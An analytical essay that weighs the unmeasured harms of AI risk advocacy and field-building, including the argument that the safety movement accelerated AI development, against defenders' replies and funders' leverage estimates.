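# Unmeasured negative effects of AI risk advocacy and field-building

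## What leverage estimates count and what they leave out

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Many people in the field recruit, train and fund others, or try to persuade companies, governments and the public to act, and do no research on AI systems themselves. Funders often argue that this indirect work does several times as much good as research. Their estimates count recruits, grants and laws, but rarely subtract for harm.

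The movement goes back to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute to build a smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think such an AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making one safe. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where many later safety researchers first learned about AI safety. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

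Most early funding for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its largest AI funder, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It began funding AI safety more than a decade ago, when the field was tiny, so it paid mainly for talent pipelines and early research centres, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Training programs grew out of this funding. MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, began as a part-time project of Stanford students, and BlueDot Impact teaches online courses.

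Policy groups such as Encode AI and the Secure AI Project came later. Both worked for SB-53, the 2025 California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* describes the campaign in some detail. Protest groups such as PauseAI, which started in 2023, demonstrate to halt the training of the most powerful models. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025.

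AI risk advocacy is work to persuade the public, companies or governments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that they should act on that risk. Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, is recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work on AI safety. The two overlap, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, counts podcasts and other public communication as field-building. Direct safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems safe, while capabilities work makes them more powerful, whatever its motive. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the action. Leverage, or the multiplier, is the good that an hour or a dollar does through other people, compared with the same hour or dollar spent on direct safety research.

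### The multiplier argument

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026), Asya Bergal, who works on capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, compares two ways to spend a small amount of time. You can do direct work, which for Bergal includes policy jobs as well as research, or you can get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. Bergal argues that the second option takes up only a small part of your own career and, if you succeed, adds a whole career to the field, so your lifetime contribution almost doubles.

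The implied gain per hour is much larger than a doubling. A career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years comes to 80,000 hours. If 100 hours of effort raise the chance that your friend switches to direct work by one percentage point, the expected gain is 800 hours of direct work, or eight times the hours spent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even a small chance of success can produce a large estimated gain.

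Bergal notes that the conclusion depends on how good your own direct work would have been and on how easily you can persuade people as able as you are. It also depends on two assumptions in the simple version: that the friend was not already on the way into the field, and that the friend's career will do good. If the friend ends up making models more powerful, the same 100 hours produce an expected 800 hours of capabilities work.

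An older form of the leverage argument was easier to check because it concerned donations. 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* compares pledging a tenth of your income to effective charities with making the same pledge and persuading a friend to join you. Giving What We Can, which organises such pledges, could check the multiplier against actual donations. By 2014 its members had given more than $6 to effective charities for every $1 the group had spent on growing its community. A donation to a charity that hands out bed nets is easy to count and fairly unlikely to do harm, whereas a career in AI is hard to value and could do either good or harm.

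Published estimates for AI safety tend to resemble the one 80,000 Hours makes for BlueDot, which has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Nearly 1,000 of those people now hold full-time AI safety jobs. Assuming the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours mentions several corrections, such as for alumni who will take jobs later and alumni who will leave, but it proposes none for what the other 6,000 people went on to do, or for any of the 1,000 whose work turns out to have done harm.

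Some leverage estimates are also given in dollars. A recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and that most of it would otherwise go unspent. That estimate may well be right, but it counts only the money spent and leaves out the effects of the spending.

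Bergal's own comparison of technical safety research and capacity-building rests on judgment, and she says she has no rigorous method for it. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for the two, and she came to think that the capacity-building team was several times as impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the gap is smaller because the opportunities in technical research have improved. She still thinks that many of the latest hires at safety organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and on Anthropic's safety teams, could start or help lead capacity-building organisations and would do more good there. This judgment informs the grants made by her team of 11, which gave away over $150 million in 2025.

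### Who answered the surveys

Bergal's main evidence is about whether persuasion works. Her team ran long surveys in 2020 and 2023 of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The 2023 survey asked 329 respondents, without offering a list, for the four things that had mattered most to their career path. 60% named at least one program or organisation that her team was funding. University groups led with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and effective altruism conferences with 12%. Respondents were free to give answers like "my partner" or "curiosity", and some did, so this is decent evidence that student societies and conferences change what people in this group do with their lives.

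Bergal's survey covered an unusual group of people: employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and early-career people who looked promising. Bergal lists the survey's main weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organisations, and people filling in a funder's questionnaire may have had that funder's programs on their minds. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

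Others tend to leave out these caveats when they repeat the number. 80,000 Hours cites the survey as showing that over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. It does not mention how Coefficient Giving picked the respondents. Bergal's team also funds 80,000 Hours, and the article thanks her for comments on a draft. Two prominent recommendations of field-building therefore rest largely on one funder's data.

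The 2020 survey is much better documented. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200, and 217 responded. Its staff and advisers chose people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and some of the advisers worked at organisations that the respondents then rated. Each respondent also had a confidential weight, a guess at the altruistic value of their career, and the answers of people with higher weights counted for more in the weighted results.

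Eli Rose, who ran the project with Claire Zabel, acknowledged that the survey yielded "primarily data about success stories". It captured very little about people who started towards this work but did not continue, and the sample would not have included people whom the movement had completely repelled.

A hypothetical AI safety course has 1,000 students. Afterwards, 100 go into safety research, 50 join teams that build stronger models, 50 decide that people who worry about AI are cranks, and 800 do nothing further. A survey of safety researchers would reach only the first 100, many of them grateful for the course. Its result would be the same if 300 students had joined the model-building teams instead of 50. Measuring the course's net effect would require following everyone who took it, and preferably similar applicants who were not admitted.

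People may also name a program as an influence even if they would have entered the field without it. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving whom Bergal quotes in support, says a career grant and a fellowship sped up his path, but that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. A top-four list of influences doesn't distinguish a program that brought someone's career forward by a year from one that was the reason they entered the field.

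The 2020 survey covered one narrow kind of harm, hindrance to respondents' own positive impact. Respondents said how each of 34 organisations, authors and forums had affected that impact, and Open Philanthropy scored the answers from minus 10 for "hindered a lot" to plus 10 for "helped a lot". Negative points came to less than 10% of the total for all but a few of the 34, and Open Philanthropy concluded that leaving them out would have changed little. These scores are useful for judging the programs as career support, but they are almost no evidence about harm to the world, because someone whose work made AI more dangerous could sincerely report that every one of these influences had helped.

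OpenAI did very well in the survey's weighted results because its employees tended to carry high weights and to say that their employer had increased their expected positive impact. Its score therefore relied on employees' judgments of their own employer, even though whether OpenAI has made the world safer or more dangerous is one of the main disagreements between the movement's critics and defenders.

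### How the people who recommend this work treat its harms

Critics allege four main kinds of damage:

- Warnings that AI would soon be immensely powerful may have worked as advertising, drawing money and talent into building it.
- People who were worried about safety founded AI companies, or joined them, and those companies then competed to build stronger systems.
- Campaigning may have tied concern about AI to one political camp and provoked organised opposition from the other.
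- Scandals, failed predictions or extreme tactics may have cost the whole field its credibility with officials and other researchers.

In a short appendix, Bergal gives examples of how capacity-building can do harm. It can misrepresent key ideas to broad audiences, alienate people who would have been sympathetic, or empower individuals who make things worse. Her examples don't include speeding up AI. She calls these effects "real and material" but thinks the benefits have likely outweighed them substantially, even counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She gives no figure for any of these harms. She has heard arguments that whole classes of this work did disproportionate harm, but she mostly leaves them aside and invites interested readers to discuss them with her in person. A full accounting would be too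 much to expect from a post meant to encourage people to change jobs, but the post recommends moving talent across a whole field, and whether that would do more good than harm depends on what she left out.

80,000 Hours goes somewhat further in its review of field-building careers, which has a section on how the work can backfire. It warns that a field-builder might steer people into less useful or even harmful work, bring in people who then do a bad job, or put off the most capable members of an audience. 80,000 Hours believes that such outcomes are significantly rarer than good ones, mainly because people notice when advice does not suit them and because one bad impression seldom drives anyone away for good. On the second point, it concedes that people who never got involved are hard to survey. It then gives one sentence to the view that the field has done mostly harm so far, by highlighting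 AI's economic potential or by linking AI safety with liberal politics. It replies that anyone who believes this has a valid reason to avoid field-building, or could support only the parts that seem beneficial. It does not estimate how likely the critics are to be right. The review's opening summary lists weak career capital, unclear entry points and lower pay as drawbacks, but does not mention backfire.

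80,000 Hours, by contrast, lists harm among the drawbacks in its advocacy review. It warns that one poorly run meeting with a lawmaker's staff can make other groups lose access, and that quarrels within the movement can alienate allies. It condemns lawbreaking and violence outright. It also points out that overly cautious advocates may play down a serious danger.

Nearly all of this concerns advocacy and field-building done badly, but the most serious charges are about work that succeeded. For example, a book might convince an investor that superintelligence is coming, and the investor might then fund a company to build it. Advising advocates to be thoughtful and know their audience does little to prevent this kind of harm, and may even help the message spread further.

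Another 80,000 Hours article, the more general *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, first published in 2018, is much more pessimistic. It argues that in "fragile fields" the potential for negative impact can equal or exceed the potential for positive impact. Warning signs include no settled reputation, poor feedback on whether anyone is succeeding, no expert consensus, and opponents who can use one group's mistakes against everyone. The article says that AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest area 80,000 Hours recommends. Someone who took that seriously would want to include an estimate of harm in the BlueDot calculation, even a very rough one.

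### Why the harms go unmeasured

These harms go unmeasured partly because they are diffuse. A program can survey its recruits, and many will respond. But extra enthusiasm for AI among investors, or extra suspicion among legislators, is spread thinly over thousands of people who have never heard of the program that contributed to it. Researchers can sometimes detect hidden harm when they have a comparison group. Scared Straight was a popular American program that took young offenders to visit prisons. Several studies compared participants with similar teenagers who had not gone on the visits and found that the program increased crime. One estimate cited by 80,000 Hours put the damage at more than $200 for each $1 spent. No one can measure the AI risk movement's effect on the history of AI this way, because there is no history without the movement to compare it with.

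Leverage estimates are more likely to miss effects that take years to appear. Even the intended benefits are slow. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy estimated a gap of two to four years between a person's first contact with these ideas and the kind of involvement that would get that person noticed. A company founded by someone worried about AI risk may take a decade to matter. Writing about the evaluation of advocacy in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt observed that political results can take decades to arrive, and that an early victory can mobilise the opposition and make later change harder. An evaluator who stops at the victory would record a gain and miss any later backlash. 80,000 Hours describes a slow harm from its own early days, when it accepted some easy publicity for the idea of earning a high salary in order to give it away. It reports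 that many people still think this is its top recommendation, despite several statements to the contrary.

Responsibility for outcomes is also shared. Teles and Schmitt note that no single organisation wins a legislative fight, although many will present themselves as the decisive force. So too many groups usually claim credit for a successful law, while none accepts blame for a harmful trend. Any one group can say, quite possibly correctly, that the race to build stronger AI would have happened without it, but if every group says so, no one's estimate includes their combined effect.

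Finally, hardly anyone's job includes looking for harm. Funders survey the people their grantees have helped to judge the grants, and grantees report their successes to funders. Finding serious harm would be awkward for both, and the people harmed are not party to the grant. The same gap exists in foreign aid, a far larger and older field. The OECD's committee of donor countries tells evaluators to consider whether a project had unintended effects, but according to *Assessing International Development Cooperation* (2021), the little available evidence suggests that few evaluations do so systematically. The study sorted 90 documents, including instructions that Dutch officials had written for evaluators. Thirty contained none of its search terms for unintended effects. Another 29 fell into a category illustrated by the brief for an evaluation of Dutch trade and investment policy, which used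 such terms but did not instruct the evaluators to look for the effects.

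## The case that the movement sped up what it feared

Acceleration, meaning the earlier arrival of advanced AI systems, could be the largest harm that leverage estimates leave out. Several critics argue that the movement's warnings, recruits and research caused it on a large scale. If they are right, and if an earlier arrival is worse, this harm could exceed all the benefits the estimates count.

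### Warning as advertisement

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium magazine, gives the simplest version of the argument. To convince people that superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could kill everyone, advocates first have to convince them that it is achievable and would be supremely powerful. An ambitious founder who accepts both points but dismisses the danger has an excellent reason to start an AI company. Even a founder who takes the danger seriously may decide to build superintelligence before someone careless does. In Landau-Taylor's account, the movement persuaded software entrepreneurs that AI was the key to the future, and they responded by making the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime.

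His other premise is that the movement could not control how people used its message. It had no agreed program and no way to discipline anyone who claimed to share its aims. So AI companies could draw on its donors and researchers, and political factions could take over the phrase "AI safety" for unrelated causes. He expects governments to react to the message as the entrepreneurs did, by building AI.

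Landau-Taylor also reports that the movement's leaders already knew about this risk. In 2013 he asked two or so of them, including the head of MIRI at the time, why they expected an awareness campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He writes that they agreed that making things worse was entirely plausible. They didn't argue that the benefits would be larger, and they didn't seem especially interested in the question. He now thinks the objection's one flaw was that it was too grandiose, because those who raised it pictured a race against foreign governments, and what came was commercial competition between American companies.

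This is one critic's memory of private conversations, published more than a decade later. A weak answer in conversation also doesn't prove that nobody had a better one. The account does suggest that at least some leaders went ahead without weighing a risk they considered realistic. Anyone who remembers it differently could rebut it by producing an analysis from the time.

Some evidence supports the claim that the risk was well known. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that long avoided public attention because it feared setting off a race to superintelligence. The article argues that this fear came true, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But the charge of advertising fits oddly with a field that mostly kept quiet. Both accounts can be true if the dangerous audience was small. A few founders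 and investors can do a lot with an idea that the general public has never heard of, and they were the people a quiet, elite movement was best placed to reach.

Landau-Taylor does not believe that acceleration was a disaster. He sees no good reason to think superintelligence is coming soon, and writes that if it were coming in this era, he would want it sooner, before American institutions decay further. He criticizes the movement for failing by its own standards. Acceleration therefore counts as a harm to subtract from a leverage estimate only if the reader accepts the movement's view that faster is worse.

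In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj compares the movement with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard withheld his findings and urged colleagues to do the same, and he pushed for an American bomb only once he believed that Germany was working on one. henryaj thinks the people worried about AI skipped the withholding stage, although it is not obvious that anyone else was then ready to spend millions of dollars on training language models. He concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

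### Pessimization

In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo argues that safety researchers played a major role in advancing AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the three leading companies. He sees this as a case of pessimization, the tendency of people or movements to produce the opposite of their stated goals. The stated goal here was to advance alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) faster than capabilities. Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and later on governance at OpenAI, so he took part in much of what he criticises.

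Ngo's explanation starts with arguments about marginal impact, the difference that one more person or project makes. These arguments depend on guesses about what would happen otherwise, and so many futures are possible that you can nearly always find one in which your preferred project helps. His main example is the overhang argument. An overhang is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in capabilities. Some safety researchers argued for advancing capabilities now, so that less unused potential would be left for a dangerous jump later.

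That could work if something else, such as the supply of chips, limited the overall pace. But Ngo observes that people in the movement found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding of what models can do, and that some worked to make visas easier for AI researchers to get or considered starting a European AI project. Each could treat some other input as the bottleneck, but once enough people do this, there is hardly a bottleneck left.

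The second ingredient is the pull of power. The projects that promise the most impact also tend to offer money, prestige and access to important people, so everyone has a reason to prefer arguments for those projects. Ngo includes himself, admitting that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI and that he once strongly downvoted a forum post criticising AI companies, apparently because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing this only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power.

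Other members might have caught these errors, but the community's norms discouraged it. Members feared criticising powerful people in public and tried hard to assume good faith, so they rarely accused anyone of self-deception or lying. For years they gave the benefit of the doubt to Altman and, to a lesser extent, to Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. In Ngo's account, these norms could let one person's rationalization become accepted strategy.

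Ngo compares marginal arguments to trying to time a stock market bubble. Suppose an adviser agrees that the market is in a bubble but offers to invest your money while prices rise and sell just before they fall. There is good reason to be very sceptical, because the adviser's success depends on what other investors do, and many of them are making the same plan and inflating the bubble by buying. A safety researcher who joins a race to steer it later is in a similar position. Ngo allows that someone could in principle account for everyone else's choices, but he trusts almost nobody in the field to do it, including himself.

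He says he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take the kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he thinks he can't do reliably. But he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their aims should not have great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them accountable.

Ngo retracted one piece of his evidence, the claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper. That OpenAI paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Commenters replied that OpenAI had kept the paper back for about six months, and that according to a well-placed source Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo answered that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and senior author of the paper. He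 still suspected that the source was too charitable. The retraction doesn't undo his argument, but much of that argument is about motives, and the episode shows how easily someone can misread motives from outcomes.

### "Someone else would have done it"

The most common defence of work that advances AI is that others would soon have done the same. The safety company Conjecture argued against it in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), well before Ngo did. Its main argument was that the defence fails when everyone uses it, because many small accelerations add up.

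Several groups' honest estimates of how much each sped up a technique can add up to far less than their combined effect. Suppose three groups of worried researchers are developing the same technique. The first will finish in January, the second in April and the third in July, while the first group with no interest in safety would finish two years after the January group. If only the January group stops, the technique arrives in April, so the January group can honestly say it sped things up by only three months. If only the April or July group stops, the technique still arrives in January. The three estimates therefore add up to three months, but if all three groups had stopped, the technique would have arrived two years later.

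Ngo thinks something like this happened with ChatGPT. He expects its makers justified the launch by saying someone else would do it, when the most likely rivals were also researchers who said they cared about safety. The size of the harm depends almost entirely on how long a less worried company would have taken to do the same, which is a historical question.

Conjecture also argues that because AI progress looks exponential for a while, a small early speed-up compounds into large effects later. This is only partly right. If capabilities double every year, a one-off gain of 10% creates a capability gap that keeps growing, but it brings every later milestone forward by only about seven weeks, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty.

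A push that raises the growth rate is much more serious than a one-time gain. If it cuts the doubling time from twelve months to eleven, a milestone ten doublings away arrives ten months sooner, and one twenty doublings away arrives twenty months sooner. A clever technique probably produces a one-time gain, whereas a product that draws billions of dollars of new investment into the field could raise the growth rate. So the compounding argument needs evidence about money and talent, not just a growth curve.

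Conjecture makes a different point about overhangs than Ngo does. It argues that using up an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner, which is itself capabilities work. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps. A small group of users around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before it became widely known, after which companies trained their models to use it. Conjecture thinks the delay slowed progress considerably.

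Conjecture's last argument is that any capabilities work needs an overwhelming case, at least for people who see more than a 10% chance that AI leads to catastrophe. Companies and investors pay well for this work, so people will find plausible reasons to do it faster than reasons not to. A single group can also go ahead without anyone else's agreement. The standard seems a sensible response to biased incentives, but applied strictly it would rule out a lot of safety research that improves AI products as a side effect.

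### Which steps depend on history

The full charge depends on four claims: the movement's warnings or recruits led people to build AI who would not otherwise have done so, those people built it sooner than anyone else would have, the earlier arrival made a bad outcome more likely, and the damage exceeds whatever good the movement did. A critic could prove the first claim and still find almost no harm if another company would have reached the same point a month later. Landau-Taylor mostly gives evidence of influence, such as who met whom and which donors funded which company, and much less evidence of what would have happened without those meetings and donations.

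Some of the criticism would hold even if the movement had not sped up AI. Three groups can't all excuse themselves by pointing at one another. If leaders ran a campaign without weighing its main risk, they made a bad decision even if they were lucky. A movement whose members won't question their allies has no good way to find its own mistakes. A funder who gives a researcher full credit for safety papers but treats the same researcher's work on stronger models as inevitable is applying a double standard, which one commenter on Ngo's post called a kind of accounting fraud.

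Ngo defines pessimization by its results, so whether the term applies depends on history more than his caution about acceleration might suggest. If safety researchers had not sped AI up at all, they might have reasoned badly and wasted their time, but they would not have produced the opposite of what they wanted. Ngo can leave open whether the acceleration was bad, but his argument requires that it happened.

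He also needs a baseline to compare the movement against. A commenter named Tom thought it very unclear whether the movement had made the world worse overall, but fairly plausible that it had pessimized its narrower aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities. He expected that alignment would be further along, at today's level of capability, if everyone worried about safety had refused to do capabilities work. Another commenter replied that pessimizing a goal should mean leaving it worse off than if you had done nothing, whereas Tom was comparing the movement with one that did only safety work. By Tom's standard, effective altruists "pessimized" animal welfare whenever some of them chose to work on AI. Tom then agreed that the movement as a whole was unlikely to have left alignment worse off, at a given level of capability, than if it had never existed.

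### Objections to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, thought he would have made the same choices as Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI. He agreed that if those choices had made things worse, he should change course. But he thought Ngo had counted the harms and assumed the benefits were near zero. Marks could imagine a worse present, in which AI systems don't reason in readable text, cause far more damage, or are useless for any task whose results are hard to check. He thought safety researchers had probably helped to avoid it.

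Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of this down to luck. He declined to do the comparison Marks wanted because he doesn't think anyone can evaluate such counterfactuals reliably, so he has no estimate of net harm. He wants the community to treat any appeal to a hard-to-check counterfactual as a rationalization unless the person making it has shown real integrity. One commenter answered that such a norm would demand too much conformity and exclude too many good strategies. The norm would also disqualify most leverage estimates, including the one for BlueDot's courses.

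Another objection is that honest disagreement explains more than self-deception does. Someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of the work on alignment has a sincere reason to want more capable systems. Ngo replies indirectly by pointing to inconsistencies. Some researchers defended language models as safer than systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Safety researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning from human feedback to the large language models they built. Ngo takes this as significant evidence of insincerity, though the researchers may have judged that a little reinforcement learning was acceptable.

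But a commenter pointed out that Christiano and a colleague, Jacob Hilton, left OpenAI for a small theoretical research group, which is surprising if attraction to power explains their earlier work. Ngo replied that the returns from working at an AI company diminish after a few years, so departures fit his account too. If his account fits both staying and leaving, career choices are weak evidence for it.

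Defenders of the overhang argument said Ngo had misread it. In their reading, earlier work makes AI arrive sooner but slows progress through the most dangerous stage, because fewer chips exist at that point. That would leave more time to study nearly dangerous systems. Another commenter doubted that it had worked out this way, since the most dangerous stage now seems likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware spending.

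Ngo's advice to choose as if you were choosing for many people can also lead to the opposite conclusion. One commenter imagined that everyone who feared AI had left the field 15 years ago. In that scenario, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on, more slowly. No head of an AI company would have warned about extinction, and the people trying to alert senators would have looked like complete outsiders. It is far from obvious whether that world would be safer, so even if you imagine everyone following your rule, you still have to estimate what would happen next.

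The best practical objection came from Jan Kulveit of ACS, a research group in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems. In early 2023 the group discussed several ideas that seemed like easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. It published none of them and continued its theoretical work. Kulveit believes that pursuing those ideas would have made the group larger and its members richer and better known, whereas it instead struggled to keep staff and raise money. Its funding improved in 2026, but he still believes people get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

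Kulveit noticed the same problem in Ngo's examples. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle and then warned the public. Someone with even better judgment might never have joined, and hardly anyone would listen to that person now. Ngo conceded that he too owes part of his audience and money to his time at OpenAI, but replied that a community that did reward restraint would achieve more in the long run. He said it could stay small and leave out people who can't live with the sacrifices.

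That might work for a small group of friends, but a funder would find it hard to copy. Anyone can claim to have held back a dangerous idea, and it is hard to tell whether holding it back mattered. One commenter had pushed EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, and was no longer sure that this had made a difference or was worth doing again. Leverage estimates also fail to capture restraint, since a group gets no credit for quietly declining to speed up AI but scores well if it speeds AI up while training safety researchers.

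## The case that the benefits outweigh the harm

One commenter on Asya Bergal's March 2026 post, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, made the acceleration charge by arguing that capacity-building has probably been strongly net negative if you count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its results. The commenter wasn't sure that you should count them.

Defenders of the movement have four replies. They argue that anyone who counts AI companies among the movement's harms should also count benefits that are equally indirect, and that the world would have been less prepared without the movement. They also argue that one more recruit adds little to an industry this large, and that it is better for cautious people to lead AI development. These replies rest on different facts, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

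### Counting benefits as broadly as costs

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, answered that if you count harms that broadly, you also need to count benefits that broadly, a rule called symmetric attribution. He said the movement has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and trying to solve the problem, and is one of the few groups whose ideas people draw on when deciding what to do about AI. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration caused by all three companies.

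He found it "pretty plausible" that capacity-building had been strongly net negative, and objected only to treating this as obvious. Applying the same attribution standard to benefits and harms doesn't by itself show which is larger. If critics have to show that nobody else would have started a similar company, defenders have to show that nobody else would have given a similar warning. The standard also counts against leverage estimates, since the one for BlueDot credits its courses with whole careers and counts no harms.

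Dylan Matthews (2026) argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* that early warnings about AI were accurate. After attending an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, he wrote that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good for poor people and animals. He now considers this an obvious mistake. He cites the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate except that they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says the actual figure is on track to reach $650–700 billion. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, and he selected these examples, so they don't measure how accurate the movement was overall, but the successes are real and most institutions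 did worse.

Being right about AI progress is different from making AI safer, and much of the forum discussion of Matthews's post was about that gap. One long-time sceptic accepted that the forecasts had been good but doubted that the movement had changed much:

- Films such as *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous machine intelligence, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings anyway.
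- AI companies would have paid for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, because customers don't want a black box.

Another commenter responded to the point about interpretability with a quick count of citations to the past year's papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI, and all three had far more than anyone else. The commenter acknowledged that which papers to include is open to dispute. Still, if customer demand explained the research, other AI companies should be doing much more of it, since they have customers too. Critics also blame the movement for the leading companies, and anyone who does so has to credit it with their safety research as well.

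A commenter estimated that Anthropic's seven co-founders could give away about $37.8 billion under their pledges to donate 80% of their wealth, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has given out in its history. Some of that could go to global health or animal welfare, though the founders still have to give it.

A more optimistic participant listed better-staffed government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, training programs and policy advocacy. Someone objected that these were all intermediate steps, and that the list didn't show that any had reduced risk or would not have happened otherwise. The optimist replied that AI has not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody can have prevented one. That seems right, but it also applies to the claim that advocacy sped up AI development. Faster development is an intermediate step too, and critics can't yet point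 to a catastrophe it caused.

Another participant, who thought there was a good case that AI safety work had helped, suggested a stronger criticism than the sceptic's. Early work may have made the race between AI companies start sooner, go faster and be more intense, because it got future leaders obsessed with the idea, introduced DeepMind's co-founders and helped OpenAI get started. The participant had not looked into the history, but called this a plausible way for the whole field to have done more harm than good. Attributing benefits and harms to the field by the same standard answers this criticism only if the benefits are actually larger.

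### Habryka's distinction

Habryka complained mainly that much capacity-building undermines what other capacity-building has achieved. He thinks some of this work is predictably extremely good for the world and some is predictably extremely bad. When another commenter asked which was which, he said that no one could sort them in a single sentence, but offered a rough test.

The bad kind mostly sends people to places where incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. The good kind puts people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, with some concern for whether their beliefs are accurate. He expected exceptions in both groups, but was confident enough to offer to register predictions about the groups as a whole.

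This would change how a funder counts successes. Bergal's post profiles nine people whose careers capacity-building influenced. Two of them work for companies that build frontier models: Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI. A standard leverage estimate counts both as gains. Under Habryka's test, the funder would want to know whether each job rewards accurate warnings or better products, and a safety job at an AI company may well reward both. The other seven, who include the founder of Apollo Research and a video host who explains AI risk, are easier to count as gains.

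The test favours Habryka's own work, since LessWrong is a forum for understanding things. It also assumes that understanding is safer than power. Anyone who sees the movement's warnings as advertising for AI would dispute that assumption. So the test works better for recruits who join AI companies than for readers who start their own.

### Arriving later but less prepared

Another reply under Bergal's post argued that without the movement, AI would have arrived later but the world would have had less time to prepare. These claims are compatible because the length of preparation depends on when it starts as well as when AI arrives.

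Suppose that without the movement, serious preparation would have begun in year *S* and dangerous AI would have arrived in year *T*, leaving *T* − *S* years to prepare. If the movement brought dangerous AI forward by *a* years and the start of preparation forward by *b* years, the world has (*T* − *S*) + (*b* − *a*) years instead. For example, if dangerous AI arrives two years earlier but preparation starts ten years earlier, the world gains eight years to prepare.

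Later years of preparation are probably worth more than earlier ones, but this argument counts them equally. One year at the field's 2025 size contains about as many working hours as twenty to forty years at its 2017 size. Later researchers also have better systems to study. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) claims that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level. If that is right, the last years before dangerous AI are the most valuable, and acceleration removes those years. In the example, if an early year is worth a tenth of a late one, the movement has given up two late years for ten early years that are together worth only one.

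Defenders can answer that the early years produced the later growth. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, told Bergal that work to get people thinking through the issues around transformative AI had probably left the world much better placed than it would otherwise have been. 80,000 Hours thinks the field would not have grown nearly as much without active field-building. But it also attributes some of the growth to public interest in language models, and that interest would presumably have come in the slower world too, once the models arrived. Attributing more of the field's growth to the models themselves makes *b* smaller.

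The reply also assumed that *a* is small. Its author did not believe that, without the acceleration, society would have had much more time to improve in ways that help with catastrophic risks. Someone who thinks the movement brought AI forward by six months can easily accept this argument, but someone who thinks it was five years would have to value the early work very highly to accept it. Any benefit from using up an overhang early would be additional and would need separate evidence.

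### What the next grant adds

The same reply argued that further field-building should speed up AI much less than early field-building did, because so much money and talent now flow into AI for unrelated reasons. If so, you could believe that the movement did net harm until 2023 and still fund a training course today. In the discussion of Matthews's post, the commenter who raised the early start of the race made the same point, that the charge is little guide to the movement's future impact if the race is already under way.

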